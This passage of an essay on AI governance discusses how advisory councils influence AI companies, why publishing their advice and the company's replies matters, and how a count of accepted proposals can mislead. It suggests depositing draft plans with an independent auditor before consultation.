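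Advisers who opposed a company's plans needed help from people the company could not easily ignore. At Google, that help came from employees. At OpenAI, both employees and investors had doubts about adult mode, and at Axon, the resignations drew public attention to the board's objections. Relying on such help is a poor way to give the public a say in AI, because employees and investors have interests of their own. If investors had expected adult mode to make large profits without scandal, the council would have had fewer allies, even though its concerns about users would have been just as serious.

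Publishing advice makes it easier for outsiders to apply pressure. OpenAI named survey proposals it had turned down and gave its reasons, so anyone can judge those reasons. The public learned of the council's objection to adult mode two months after the meeting, from a newspaper citing unnamed sources. A company could agree to publish a panel's advice with its own reply, as Meta does with the Oversight Board's recommendations, while withholding any details that would help people misuse the model.

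A count of accepted proposals would still mislead. A company could adopt nine clarifications, refuse the one change that would cost it money, and report that it had accepted 90 per cent of the advice. It could also accept only proposals it already planned to carry out. To measure the effect of a panel or a survey, the company would have to record its plans before asking for advice, then publish them with the advice and the final decision. For the rule on naming a likely diagnosis, it could deposit its draft with an independent auditor, consult the physicians or the public, and then publish what had changed.
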